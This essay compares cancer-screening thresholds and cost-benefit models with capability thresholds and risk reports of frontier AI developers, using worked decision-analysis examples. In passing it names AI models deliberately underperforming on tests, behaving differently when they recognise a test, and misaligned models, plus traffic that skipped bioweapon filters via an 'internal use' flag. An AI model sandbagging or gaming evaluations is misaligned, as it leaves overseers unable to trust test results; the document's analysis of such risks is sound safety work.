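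The paper's main result is that testing can fail in two ways. Evaluators can increasingly underestimate the danger as systems improve, or they can notice too late that a system has crossed a threshold. Spending the whole budget on tests near today's capability level leads to the first failure when progress speeds up. Spending it all on tests at a distant threshold leaves evaluators unable to track the trend towards it, and perhaps without time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between the two. They also show how competition could weaken testing. If developers spend heavily on tests at first and then cut back to release models sooner, the early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the error grows suddenly once systems have advanced beyond the levels tested.

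The formula can also help with choosing a threshold, though the paper doesn't pursue this very far. If a developer wants a 95% chance of noticing before a model reaches the level at which the developer expects serious harm, A has to be about 3. The threshold must then be below that level by 3 divided by the rate. This is 1.5 levels with the better tests and 6 with the weaker ones, so weaker tests require a lower threshold.

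A lower threshold has drawbacks too, and Bova and colleagues' model represents them much less completely than CISNET's modelling does. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that tests never give a false positive. They also leave out the harm that a capability leads to and the burden of responding to it. Under these assumptions, more testing is always better and an earlier trigger never does harm, so a mammography model built the same way would favour screening everyone every year from birth.

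A steady rate also treats the tests at each level as independent chances of detection. That would be wrong for a system that deliberately underperforms, since it might hide its ability on all of them at once. The numbers are also only illustrative. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by two testing organizations, Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that it would be difficult to estimate real sensitivity rates from them. The paper is useful for showing the direction of an effect, but not for setting a threshold.

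### What a CISNET for AI thresholds would need

The missing half of such a model would link a capability to harm. For misuse, it would have to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack, how often they try, how much a given AI model raises their chance of success, and how much damage a successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the expected harm with and without the AI model. Adding the effects of safeguards, including how much they hinder users, would then let a developer compare thresholds.

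Multiplying the four estimates also compounds their uncertainty. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine in either direction, making the top of its range about 81 times the bottom. By comparison, CISNET's least certain result for the recommended schedule, the number of overdiagnosed cancers, runs from 4 to 37, about a ninefold range. There is some experimental evidence for one of the four estimates, the gain in success, but Hong and colleagues' estimate for novices in the laboratory ran from a slight hindrance to well over a doubling.

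CISNET's teams can narrow their ranges by checking their models against decades of American cancer records and fixing any model that fails to reproduce them. AI modelers could try something similar for ordinary cybercrime, using records of attacks and losses. But there are almost no records of biological attacks that kill thousands, so a team could defend nearly any estimate. Six teams might still agree, but perhaps only because they relied on the same few experts, much as the CISNET teams agree on false positives because they use data from the same clinics.

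It would still help if developers gave every team the same test results, refusal rates and incident reports. If the teams then reached different answers, readers would know that the difference came from the teams' assumptions and not their data. *Comparing CISNET Breast Cancer Models Using the Maximum Clinical Incidence Reduction Methodology*, by the CISNET researchers van den Broek, van Ravesteyn and colleagues, examines how each model's structure and assumptions influence its predictions. The teams would also need some independence from the developers. The USPSTF and a government agency helped decide what the 2024 simulations should cover, but the agency had no part in running them or approving the results.

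The efficiency frontier may be the easiest part to borrow, because finding a dominated option doesn't require knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's first classifiers against weapons requests are dominated because their successors do the same job with far less computing. But Claude Sonnet 5 blocked more toxin sequences than Claude Opus 4.8 and also more harmless ones, so neither dominates the other. Choosing between them requires deciding how many researchers it is acceptable to block for each additional toxin blocked.

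AI modelers should probably not copy the assumption of full adherence, or should at least also run the model without it. For AI, full adherence would mean that a developer runs every planned test and responds to every trigger as its framework requires. Bova and colleagues list reasons to doubt that developers will do this, including the temptation to dismiss a warning as a false positive when a release date is close. A threshold that performs well under full adherence may do worse in practice than a cruder one that is harder to dispute.

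AI modellers would also have to work faster than the cancer teams did. CISNET's rounds of mammography modelling came seven and eight years apart, and its teams simulate women's lives over decades under screening rules that they assume will not change. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after release. A group of AI modellers would have to keep its models running and replace the inputs as each new system arrived, with less time for review.

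Such a group could quickly publish each team's answer, as CISNET does. Anyone can look up which CISNET model gave 3.2 deaths averted and which gave 0.9, and ask why. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level, outsiders saw only the company's conclusion. If six teams had published their answers, and four had put Astra above the threshold and two below it, outsiders could have seen how close the decision was and which assumptions it depended on.

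## Choosing the cut-off and stating the trade-off behind it

Whether women should start having mammograms at 40 instead of 50 depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a death, and no trial or simulation can settle that comparison. Doctors face the same problem whenever a diagnosis is in doubt, and a simple formula shows where the comparison enters the decision.

### The probability at which to act

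Suppose a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy for a man who has a dangerous cancer with probability p. If he has the cancer, the biopsy leaves him better off by B, the benefit of acting when it is needed minus the side effects of treatment. If he doesn't, it leaves him worse off by C, the total harm from acting needlessly.

On average, the biopsy changes his prospects by pB − (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when this is above zero, so when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(C + B) > C, and therefore:

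act when p > C ÷ (C + B)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975. The action threshold, the value on the right, is a probability, whereas a capability threshold is a level of ability.

Only the ratio of C to B matters. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, the action threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A doctor who orders biopsies when the risk of cancer reaches 10% accepts up to nine needless ones for each cancer found, even if she has never thought about it that way.

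Overdiagnosis raises the threshold. If a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and finding a dangerous cancer does 9 units of good, the threshold is 10%. Now suppose that half of the cancers found are harmless, and that finding and treating a harmless one is as bad as three needless biopsies. The average benefit of finding a cancer is then half of 9 minus half of 3, which is 3, and the threshold rises to 25%.

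This may help explain why the guideline that the American Cancer Society (2026) published in November counts a PSA level as elevated from 3.0 at ages 45 to 69, but only from 6.5 at ages 70 to 74. Older men have fewer years to gain and more harmless cancers, so B is smaller for them. But PSA also rises with age in healthy men, so the same probability of cancer may correspond to a higher PSA level in an older man.

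### Net benefit as a way to compare tests

In 2006, the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the same idea into a score for a test. With t for the action threshold and n for the number of people tested:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

The first term is the share of people the test correctly flags. The second is the share it wrongly flags, multiplied by a weight, C ÷ B, that converts false positives into the same units as true positives. At a threshold of 10% the weight is one-ninth, so nine false positives cancel one true positive.

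The invented test flagged 90 sick people and 990 healthy ones among 10,000. At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel one true positive, so the 990 false positives cancel 110 true positives. The net benefit is −20 per 10,000 people, and testing nobody would be better. At a threshold of 5%, it takes 19 false positives to cancel one true positive, so the 990 cancel only about 52 and the net benefit is +38. Two doctors who agree on every fact about this test could still disagree about using it because they choose different thresholds.

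The score also shows which of two improvements to a test is worth more. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% would find 9 more sick people, while raising the specificity by the same amount would spare 891 healthy people a false alarm. Raising the specificity is better for anyone who would not accept 99 extra false alarms to find one more case.

Vickers and Elkin recommend plotting the net benefit of each test over a range of thresholds. If one test has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might hold, doctors can choose it without agreeing on an exchange rate. But the formula counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a true positive, so a cancer screening panel that relied on it would give a test credit for finding cancers that are better left alone. Screening panels therefore compare harms with deaths averted.

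### The exchange rates that panels imply

By CISNET's medians, starting mammograms at 40 averts 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women, at the price of 503 more false-positive recalls, 65 more benign biopsies and 2 more overdiagnosed cancers. Dividing each harm by 1.3 gives the price of one extra death averted:

- about 387 false-positive recalls
- 50 benign biopsies
- 1.5 overdiagnosed cancers.

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force reports the deaths averted, an increase of about 60% in false positives and the two overdiagnosed cancers, but it does not calculate the harms per death averted. By giving the earlier start a B grade, it implied that averting one death is worth at least that many harms, and it might have accepted many more.

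One decision also can't show how much weight the panel gives each harm. If a benign biopsy is as bad as five recalls and an overdiagnosed cancer is as bad as 100, the total harm is equivalent to about 790 recalls per death averted. If overdiagnosis is ten times worse than that, the total rises to about 2,100. The estimates also vary between models, from roughly 160 recalls per death averted in the model most favorable to early screening to 560 in the least favorable.

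In 2016, the panel gave the same change a C, when the models put the price at 576 recalls per death averted. If nothing else had mattered, its limit would lie somewhere between 387 and 576. But other decisions by the panel don't fit a single limit on false alarms:

| Change in mammography | False-positive recalls per extra death averted | Overdiagnosed cancers per extra death averted | USPSTF's position in 2024 |
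|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 40, not 50 | 387 | 1.5 | Recommended (B) |
| Continue to 79, not 74 | 80 | 3.8 | Insufficient evidence (I) |
| Every year at 40–74, not every two years | 343 | 3.3 | Not recommended |

(The last row divides differences between medians, because CISNET's median of the differences isn't at hand for it. The same method would give 335 recalls for the first row.)

Screening women until 79 leads to far fewer false alarms per death averted than starting at 40, while yearly screening leads to about as many. Both options involve more than twice as much overdiagnosis as starting at 40, which may be part of the reason the panel did not recommend them. The review that McCrear summarized in November 2026 found that PSA testing led to about 75 men with false positives and 10 overdiagnosed cancers for each death prevented, so it looks better than starting mammography at 40 on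 false alarms and much worse on overdiagnosis. The panel gave PSA testing a C grade in 2018, when the European trial had found 27 extra diagnoses per death prevented.

The panel's stated objection to both of the mammography options was a lack of evidence.

### Why certainty counts as well as size

The USPSTF assigns its grades from a grid that combines the size of the net benefit with the panel's certainty about it.

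| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit, or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

High certainty means further studies are unlikely to change the conclusion. Moderate certainty means they might, and even a very large benefit then gets at most a B grade. With low certainty, the panel does not judge the size of the benefit.

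The panel applies its exchange rate between benefits and harms when it chooses a column. The grade definitions don't specify a figure for where a small benefit ends and a moderate one begins. Two members could accept all of CISNET's estimates and still choose different columns because one gives more weight to false alarms, but outsiders would see only the final letter grade.

The C grade leaves close calls to the individual because the right choice can depend on how much harm a person would accept for the benefit. At 10 overdiagnosed cancers per death prevented, PSA testing suits a man who would accept 20 but not one who would accept only 5, even if their cancer risk is the same. Any uniform recommendation would be wrong for one of them, so the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force advises men to discuss the test with a clinician and bring their "values and preferences" into the decision. When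 the net benefit is large, few people weigh harms and benefits differently enough to change the choice, and a general recommendation suits nearly everyone.

An I statement differs from a C grade because the panel doesn't know whether the benefits and harms are closely balanced. In 2024 it issued an I statement on extra scans for women with dense breasts, who make up nearly half of all women. The DENSE trial had offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and a clear mammogram. The women offered MRI had 2.2 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 4.7 among those offered only mammograms. MRI also produced about 80 false positives per 1,000 women scanned. The panel found no studies showing whether such scans reduce illness or deaths from breast cancer, so it couldn't weigh a health benefit against the false positives.

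Declining to judge still has consequences. In 2015, more than half of American women aged 75 or over reported having had a mammogram in the past two years. Without advice either way, many will presumably keep being screened.

The panel leaves out cost so that its grade is a medical judgment about whether a service improves health. It notes that decisions about policy and insurance coverage involve other considerations. This separation made more sense before the Affordable Care Act tied insurance coverage to the grades.

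### Two answers on PSA testing in 2026

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in the four UK nations, does consider cost. It reconsidered PSA testing on March 26, 2026. Its decision paper, *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026), again recommends against a program for all men and supports testing only for a small group with a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026) reports that the government accepted this advice on June 2 and expects to start screening in England in 2027.

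The American Cancer Society, a charity that issues its own guidelines, moved in the other direction in November and now recommends regular prostate cancer testing, though doctors should still make sure that men understand the benefits and harms before they start. The society had previously wanted men to make an informed decision because the overall value of early detection was uncertain, according to *ACS Recommendations on Prostate Cancer Screening* (2010), a summary of its earlier guideline.

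| Group | UK National Screening Committee | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Men at average risk | No program | Every 2 years at 50–69 |
| Black men | No program, because the balance is unknown | Every year at 45–69 |
| Men with a family history | Every 2 years at 45–61, only with a BRCA2 variant | Every year at 45–69 if the history is strong |

Both bodies' main evidence was the European trial's 23-year results, published in October 2025, before either decision. The society emphasizes that PSA testing "significantly reduces prostate cancer mortality", while the committee calls the reduction small. Both descriptions fit the trial, in which deaths from prostate cancer fell by 13% in relative terms and 0.22 percentage points in absolute terms. Both bodies also commissioned models. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) reports that the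 British model's predictions almost exactly matched the trial's 23-year results on deaths and overdiagnosis.

The society and the committee do disagree about some of the evidence, especially on what happens after a diagnosis. The society argues that doctors can now avoid many needless biopsies and treatments. Prostate Cancer Research (2026), a British charity that opposed the committee's draft, makes a similar point, citing national audit figures that show the share of men with low-risk cancer who had surgery or radiotherapy falling from 16% in 2018–19 to 7% in the latest data. The committee replies that more than half of the men who start on active surveillance have such treatment within 15 years. The figures may be compatible if the audit mostly captures treatment soon after diagnosis.

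The committee overstates the harm in one passage. It writes that about 80% of men whose cancer is found by screening could safely leave it untreated, and that they "will therefore receive treatment they do not need". But some of these men stay on surveillance instead of being treated. The passage is also hard to reconcile with the committee's own model, in which half of the cancers found at age 60 are overdiagnosed.

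The two bodies responded differently to the lack of evidence on screening Black men. Some British studies suggest that one in four Black men develops prostate cancer, compared with one in eight White men, but the screening trials included too few Black men to show how much screening benefits them. The society recommends testing Black men earlier and more often because their risk is higher. The committee did not recommend a screening program for them because it could not tell whether one would do more good than harm.

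Health systems also affect the evidence. The first version of the British model used American data suggesting that Black men have more aggressive cancers. The modelers later dropped this assumption, partly because a lack of insurance may lead Black men in the United States to see a doctor later, which would make their cancers look more aggressive at diagnosis.

Values enter the British model through quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in perfect health counts as one QALY, and a year with pain or other symptoms might count as three-quarters. To estimate the loss from a diagnosis, the modelers used a questionnaire called EQ-5D to compare men who had prostate cancer with men of the same age who didn't. The questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. It has no question about incontinence or impotence, which the committee names as the main harms of screening.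 These harms count only if they affect a man's answers to the questions on other topics, so the model may understate them.

A small change in these values can reverse the result. Suppose that preventing a death from prostate cancer adds 8 years of healthy life, and that screening causes 10 overdiagnoses for each death prevented. If each overdiagnosed man loses 0.05 QALYs a year for 15 years, together they lose 7.5, and screening does slightly more good than harm. At 0.06 a year they lose 9, and screening does net harm. Many people who responded to the committee's consultation thought that survival was worth the side effects, which amounts to choosing a lower value for the yearly loss. The committee answered that it had to consider everyone who would be invited, including men who would suffer the side effects without living any longer.

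Finally, there is the price. The committee values each QALY at £20,000 and subtracts the extra spending:

net monetary benefit = (QALYs gained × £20,000) − extra cost

A program can fail this test because it harms health or because it costs too much for the health it adds. Suppose a program gained 10 QALYs and cost £300,000 per 1,000 men. At £20,000 per QALY, its net monetary benefit would be −£100,000, although the men would be healthier on average. At £30,000 per QALY, it would break even.

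The committee's documents sometimes blur these two reasons. Its decision paper says that general screening did not do more good than harm "at reasonable cost". The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) omit that phrase and say that screening did not do more good than harm, using the usual price per QALY. The final recommendation says that screening most men is likely to cause more harm than good and does not mention cost. A man deciding whether to have a PSA test needs to know whether it would be bad for him or merely poor value for the National Health Service (NHS), and the wording makes this hard to tell.

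The society doesn't have to fit its advice into a public budget. It also addresses a country where many men already have PSA tests without an organized program, so regular testing with careful follow-up might be better than what they get now. The British modelers also had trouble comparing screening with existing testing, because the records didn't show how many men without symptoms were already being tested. The committee's decision doesn't stop a British man from asking his doctor for a test, so for men who want one, the two countries' policies differ less than the headlines suggest.

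The BRCA2 exception follows the logic of the action threshold. The committee says treatment would have the same side effects for men with BRCA2 variants as for other men. But men with these variants are more likely to have cancer at a younger age, and their cancers tend to be aggressive, so both p and B are higher. The committee's November draft also included men with BRCA1 variants, but the committee dropped them after published data indicated that their risk was not high enough. The committee added the family-history condition because BRCA2 carriers from affected families have a higher risk than other carriers.

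### The trade-offs behind AI thresholds

None of the capability thresholds quoted earlier puts a number on its trade-off, as the committee does with its £20,000. Someone who disagrees with the committee's figure can put £30,000 into the formula and see what changes, but they can't adjust the word "significantly" in Anthropic's weapons threshold in the same way.

The developers' decisions still imply exchange rates, as the USPSTF's do. OpenAI, with Astra, and Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4, tightened their controls when they could not rule out that the model needed them. Acting on such a weak finding suggests a low action threshold, but "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 5% or 1%. At 5%, a developer accepts up to 19 needless triggers for each needed one, and at 1%, up to 99.

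These AI developers also respond to weak evidence in the opposite way from screening panels. When the USPSTF is too unsure to judge, it makes no recommendation, and the UK committee did not recommend a program for Black men. The developers apply the safeguards while they are still unsure. This difference can be defended. A screening program acts on healthy people who would otherwise be left alone, so its supporters should have to show that it helps. Releasing an AI model exposes outsiders to a new risk, so it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company that wants to release it.

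Exchange rates are easier to calculate for refusals. In the *BioFirewall* tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 6.4 percentage points more of the toxin sequences than Claude Opus 4.8, and 31 points more of the benign ones. If users submitted equal numbers of each, Sonnet 5 would block about 5 extra benign sequences for each extra toxin. If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, it would block about 4,800. Anthropic may not have intended either ratio. Many researchers study toxins for good reasons, so the number of harmless users blocked per attack prevented would be higher still.

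### The argument for stating an acceptable risk

One way to make the trade-off explicit is to state how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*: a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A developer, or preferably a regulator, would first set the limit. Analysts would then trace the ways a model could lead to that harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the required safeguards would be those expected to bring the risk back within the limit.

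Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit on risk in advance would make safety spending more consistent. A company that tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from one kind of misuse and a one-in-a-thousand chance from another, equally severe kind could probably reduce its total risk by moving money from the first to the second. A limit set in advance would also make it harder for a company with a finished model waiting for release to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. And because the limit would apply to the risk, the developer could change its safeguards as better ones appeared, as Anthropic did when it replaced its first classifiers with much cheaper ones.

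Yet Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on risk thresholds alone, mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to trace them all, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Companies can also choose convenient capability tests, but an outsider can rerun a test more easily than check a series of guesses about attackers. They recommend using risk thresholds as one consideration among several when setting capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions.

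This seems right for now, though it hides much of the uncertainty. Suppose that analysts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a model at one in 10,000, and that they could be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction, as in the earlier example with four uncertain estimates. The true figure might be between one in 90,000 and about one in 1,100. If the limit were one in 5,000, the model would pass on the central estimate but fail on the highest. A capability threshold derived from these estimates would look much more definite than the estimates themselves.

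Choosing a limit is also difficult, and AI companies can't simply adopt one from another industry. If a billion people used an AI service for an hour a week, aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would allow about one catastrophe every week.

The British nuclear industry has two limits for the risk of death a plant poses to a member of the public, which Koessler and colleagues also cite. A risk above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a model exposed everyone in a country of 70 million to a one-in-a-million risk each year, the expected toll would be 70 deaths a year. That is the same as an attack that kills 1,000 people about every 14 years, which few people would call broadly acceptable.

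A limit designed for AI would have to account for a model's benefits, the burden of its safeguards and the uncertainty of the estimates. Koessler and colleagues describe these as value judgments that whoever sets the limit has to make. Some industries handle such judgments by asking the people at risk to consent, much as the USPSTF does when it gives PSA testing a C grade. Consent won't work for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the possible victims include people who have never used it.

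A threshold can be useful without a very good justification, and the UK committee's £20,000 per QALY is an example. The committee chose this figure largely because screening bodies had used it before, and admits that experts disagree about the right one. But it applies the same threshold to men with a BRCA2 variant as to men in general, and critics can recalculate the result with a different figure. A published limit on AI risk could be used in the same way, provided the developer also published the range of its estimates and said which end it had compared with the limit.

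## A worked threshold analysis for an AI model

Anthropic's policy already requires something close to the UK committee's weighing of gains against harms. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that includes a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether and why it believes the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. The reports from February and August 2026 show how much of this weighing Anthropic quantifies.

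### What Anthropic's risk reports quantify

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk in words. It rates the risks from sabotage by an AI model and from the production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from novel weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty. It also describes the benefits mostly in words, with a few counts, such as the 10,000 or more scientists who had used the company's research connectors in the previous 28 days. The report concludes that developing and releasing models passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but it puts no value on the benefits and does not estimate what would be lost through a delay.

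If the risks are as low as these ratings suggest, almost any benefit is enough to pass the test, so the conclusion depends on the ratings. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its rating for automated research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so, as METR pointed out, the judgment about its abilities was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

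Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) adds larger counts of benefits. For example, people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. Comparing that benefit with a risk would require estimating how much harm the flaws would have done and how many of them defenders would have found with another company's model.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more formal argument about the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act unethically or against their developer's stated principles. As the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report defines this risk as the probability that a problem occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. But it fills in this formula with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader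 might take these to mean a 5% chance of a problem and a 45% chance that nobody prevents the harm, which multiply to 2.25%. Another might read them as 0.1% and 25%, which multiply to 0.025%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of 90 even though both readers agreed with every sentence.

The company also raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed. The policy doesn't attach a response to either rating, so it is hard to tell what the change should lead to. But if the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic wants to continue partly because other companies' models pose risks anyway, the policy requires the report to compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what Anthropic has done to promote regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision,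 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

For novel biological weapons, the August report does give numbers. By thezvi's account, it puts the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%. If one succeeds, the chance that the weapon is used, deliberately or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of use between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. The overall estimates the report discusses run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten actors. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi thinks even the top is too low. But because the report estimates each step separately, he could say which of the three he disagreed with, which would be much harder if it had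 only called the risk "low".

Outsiders have also reviewed parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. The company also supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

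### A case with invented numbers

All the numbers in this case are invented. A developer has trained a new model and can release it with ordinary protections, add stronger safeguards, or pause. Based on earlier models, the developer estimates a 10% chance that this one is dangerous. The developer's evaluation is 90% sensitive and 80% specific.

Out of 100 such models, 10 would be dangerous, and the evaluation would flag 9 of them. It would also flag 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 9 in 27 chance, or 33%, of being dangerous. Of the 73 models that the evaluation would clear, one would be dangerous, so a cleared model has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous.

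H is the average loss expected from releasing a dangerous model with ordinary protections. Stronger safeguards cost 1 unit and remove 80% of that loss. A pause costs 20 units and removes all of it. If a unit is $10 million, the pause costs $200 million, the figure used earlier for acting needlessly. An H of 60 is then $600 million, equal to a 0.3% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, and an H of 600 is equal to a 3% chance.

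With p for the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- no action: pH
- safeguards: 1 + 0.2pH
- pause: 20

Safeguards beat no action when they prevent more than they cost, so when 0.8pH > 1. A pause costs 19 units more than safeguards and removes the remaining fifth of the loss, so it beats them when 0.2pH > 19. This is the earlier rule for a biopsy, extended to a third option:

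- add safeguards when p > 1 ÷ (0.8H)
- pause when p > 19 ÷ (0.2H)

With H at 60, safeguards are worthwhile above a probability of 2.1%. A pause would need a probability of 158%, so it is never the best choice. With H at 600, safeguards are worthwhile above 0.2% and a pause above 16%.

| Expected loss | H = 60, negative | H = 60, positive | H = 600, negative | H = 600, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
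| No action | 0.8 | 20 | 8.2 | 200 |
| Safeguards | 1.2 | 5 | 2.6 | 41 |
| Pause | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Best choice | No action | Safeguards | Safeguards | Pause |

The same positive result calls for safeguards in one case and a pause in the other. A framework that prescribes a single response to a positive result therefore rests on an assumption about H, even if that assumption is unstated.

The decision also depends heavily on the assumption that safeguards remove 80% of the expected loss. With H at 600 and a positive result, safeguards that removed 95% would bring the total to 11 units, including the cost of the safeguards, and the developer wouldn't need to pause. The break-even point is about 90%. A developer that expects to face this choice has a strong reason to improve its safeguards beforehand.

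It should also measure them as they work in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month failure covered in the August report. According to thezvi, it involved about 50,000 people, and the traffic skipped the filters because it carried an "internal use" flag. A filter can do well in testing and still protect less than expected because some traffic never reaches it. A filter that removes 90% of the expected loss where it runs removes 80% overall if one in nine dangerous users bypasses it.

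### When the test cannot change the decision

An evaluation is useful for this decision only if a positive result would lead to a different choice from a negative one. In the invented case, that depends on H:

| H | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | No action | No action |
| 4 to 91 | No action | Safeguards |
| 91 to 285 | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 285 to about 6,900 | Safeguards | Pause |
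| Above about 6,900 | Pause | Pause |

In three of the five rows, the developer could skip the test and do the same thing. In the middle row, perhaps the least expected, the possible loss is large enough to justify safeguards even after a negative result but too small to justify a pause after a positive one.

Even where the test matters, its value can be small. Without the test, the developer would add safeguards at both values of H, since 10% lies above the threshold for safeguards and below the one for a pause. With H at 60, the test lowers the average loss from 2.2 units to 1.95, so it is worth running only if running it adds less than 0.25 units of loss. With H at 600, it lowers the average loss from 13 units to 7.3, so the limit rises to 5.7 units.

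Odds are the easiest way to recalculate these probabilities for a test with different accuracy. The prior odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies them by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and makes the odds 1 to 2. A negative result multiplies the prior odds by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one-eighth, and makes them 1 to 72. These odds are equivalent to the 33% and 1.4% calculated earlier.

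With H at 600, different tests would have these effects:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance after a negative result | Chance after a positive result | Choice after each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.4% | 33% | Safeguards; pause |
| 50% | 80% | 6.5% | 22% | Safeguards; pause |
| 99% | 80% | 0.14% | 35% | No action; pause |
| 90% | 40% | 2.7% | 14% | Safeguards; safeguards |

The second test leads to the same choices as the first, but it misses half of the dangerous models instead of a tenth, and the average loss rises from 7.3 units to 11.4. The third test is so sensitive that a negative result justifies leaving out the safeguards. The last test's specificity is below about 47%, the point at which false alarms become so common that a positive result no longer justifies a pause. If models behave differently when they recognize a test, the test may be less sensitive than the developer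 thinks, which would make a negative result less reassuring.

### Guessed priors and missing probabilities

An obvious complaint is that the prior of 10% is a guess, since no developer has a record of hundreds of similar models.

The guess can be rough, though. With H at 600, any prior between 4% and 60% leads to safeguards after a negative result and a pause after a positive one, so two experts could differ by a factor of 15 and still recommend the same policy. With H at 60, the range is 0.5% to 14.5%. If the experts' estimates fall on opposite sides of a limit, they at least know which disagreement to work on.

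H may be the harder number to estimate, but Anthropic's August figures give a rough range. The company says a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars, and it expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage. Taking "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion, a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade comes to between $1 billion and $400 billion a year in expected damages. If a dangerous model would raise this threat by 1% for one year, which is another invented figure, H would be between $10 million and $4 billion, or between 1 and 400 units. An H of 1 unit would justify no action whatever the test result, while an H of 400 units would justify a pause after a positive one.

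Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, argue for using numbers anyway. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None provided for estimating probabilities, stated how much risk would be acceptable after all precautions, or specified how many false alarms the company would accept to avoid missing a dangerous model. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

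The "unreasonable confidence" in the title is largely confidence in negative results. Collman and colleagues argue that several frameworks treat a test result as the full extent of a model's abilities, when it is only a lower bound. In the invented case, a developer that took a negative result as an all-clear would be treating p as zero instead of 1.4%. With H at 600, it would release the model with ordinary protections, and the expected loss would be 8.2 units instead of the 2.6 expected with safeguards.

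They also object that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a positive result but had no way to detect a false negative. Retesting is reasonable, but it shouldn't restore full confidence. If the evaluation flags a model and an equally accurate, independent retest clears it, the model still has a 5.9% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify safeguards at either value of H.

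Dangers that nobody thought to test for are a harder problem. Collman and colleagues say that even a rough guess, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by some unforeseen route, would be better than giving no estimate. Suppose that in this case an unforeseen route could lead to a loss of 600, that the safeguards would do nothing about it and that a pause would prevent it. After a negative result, safeguards remain the better choice only if the chance of this loss is below 2.9%. The developer should therefore pause if the chance is 5%, even though its evaluation found nothing, but not if it is 2%. Assuming that a pause would prevent the loss probably overstates the benefit of pausing, since a developer may not find an unforeseen danger however long it waits.

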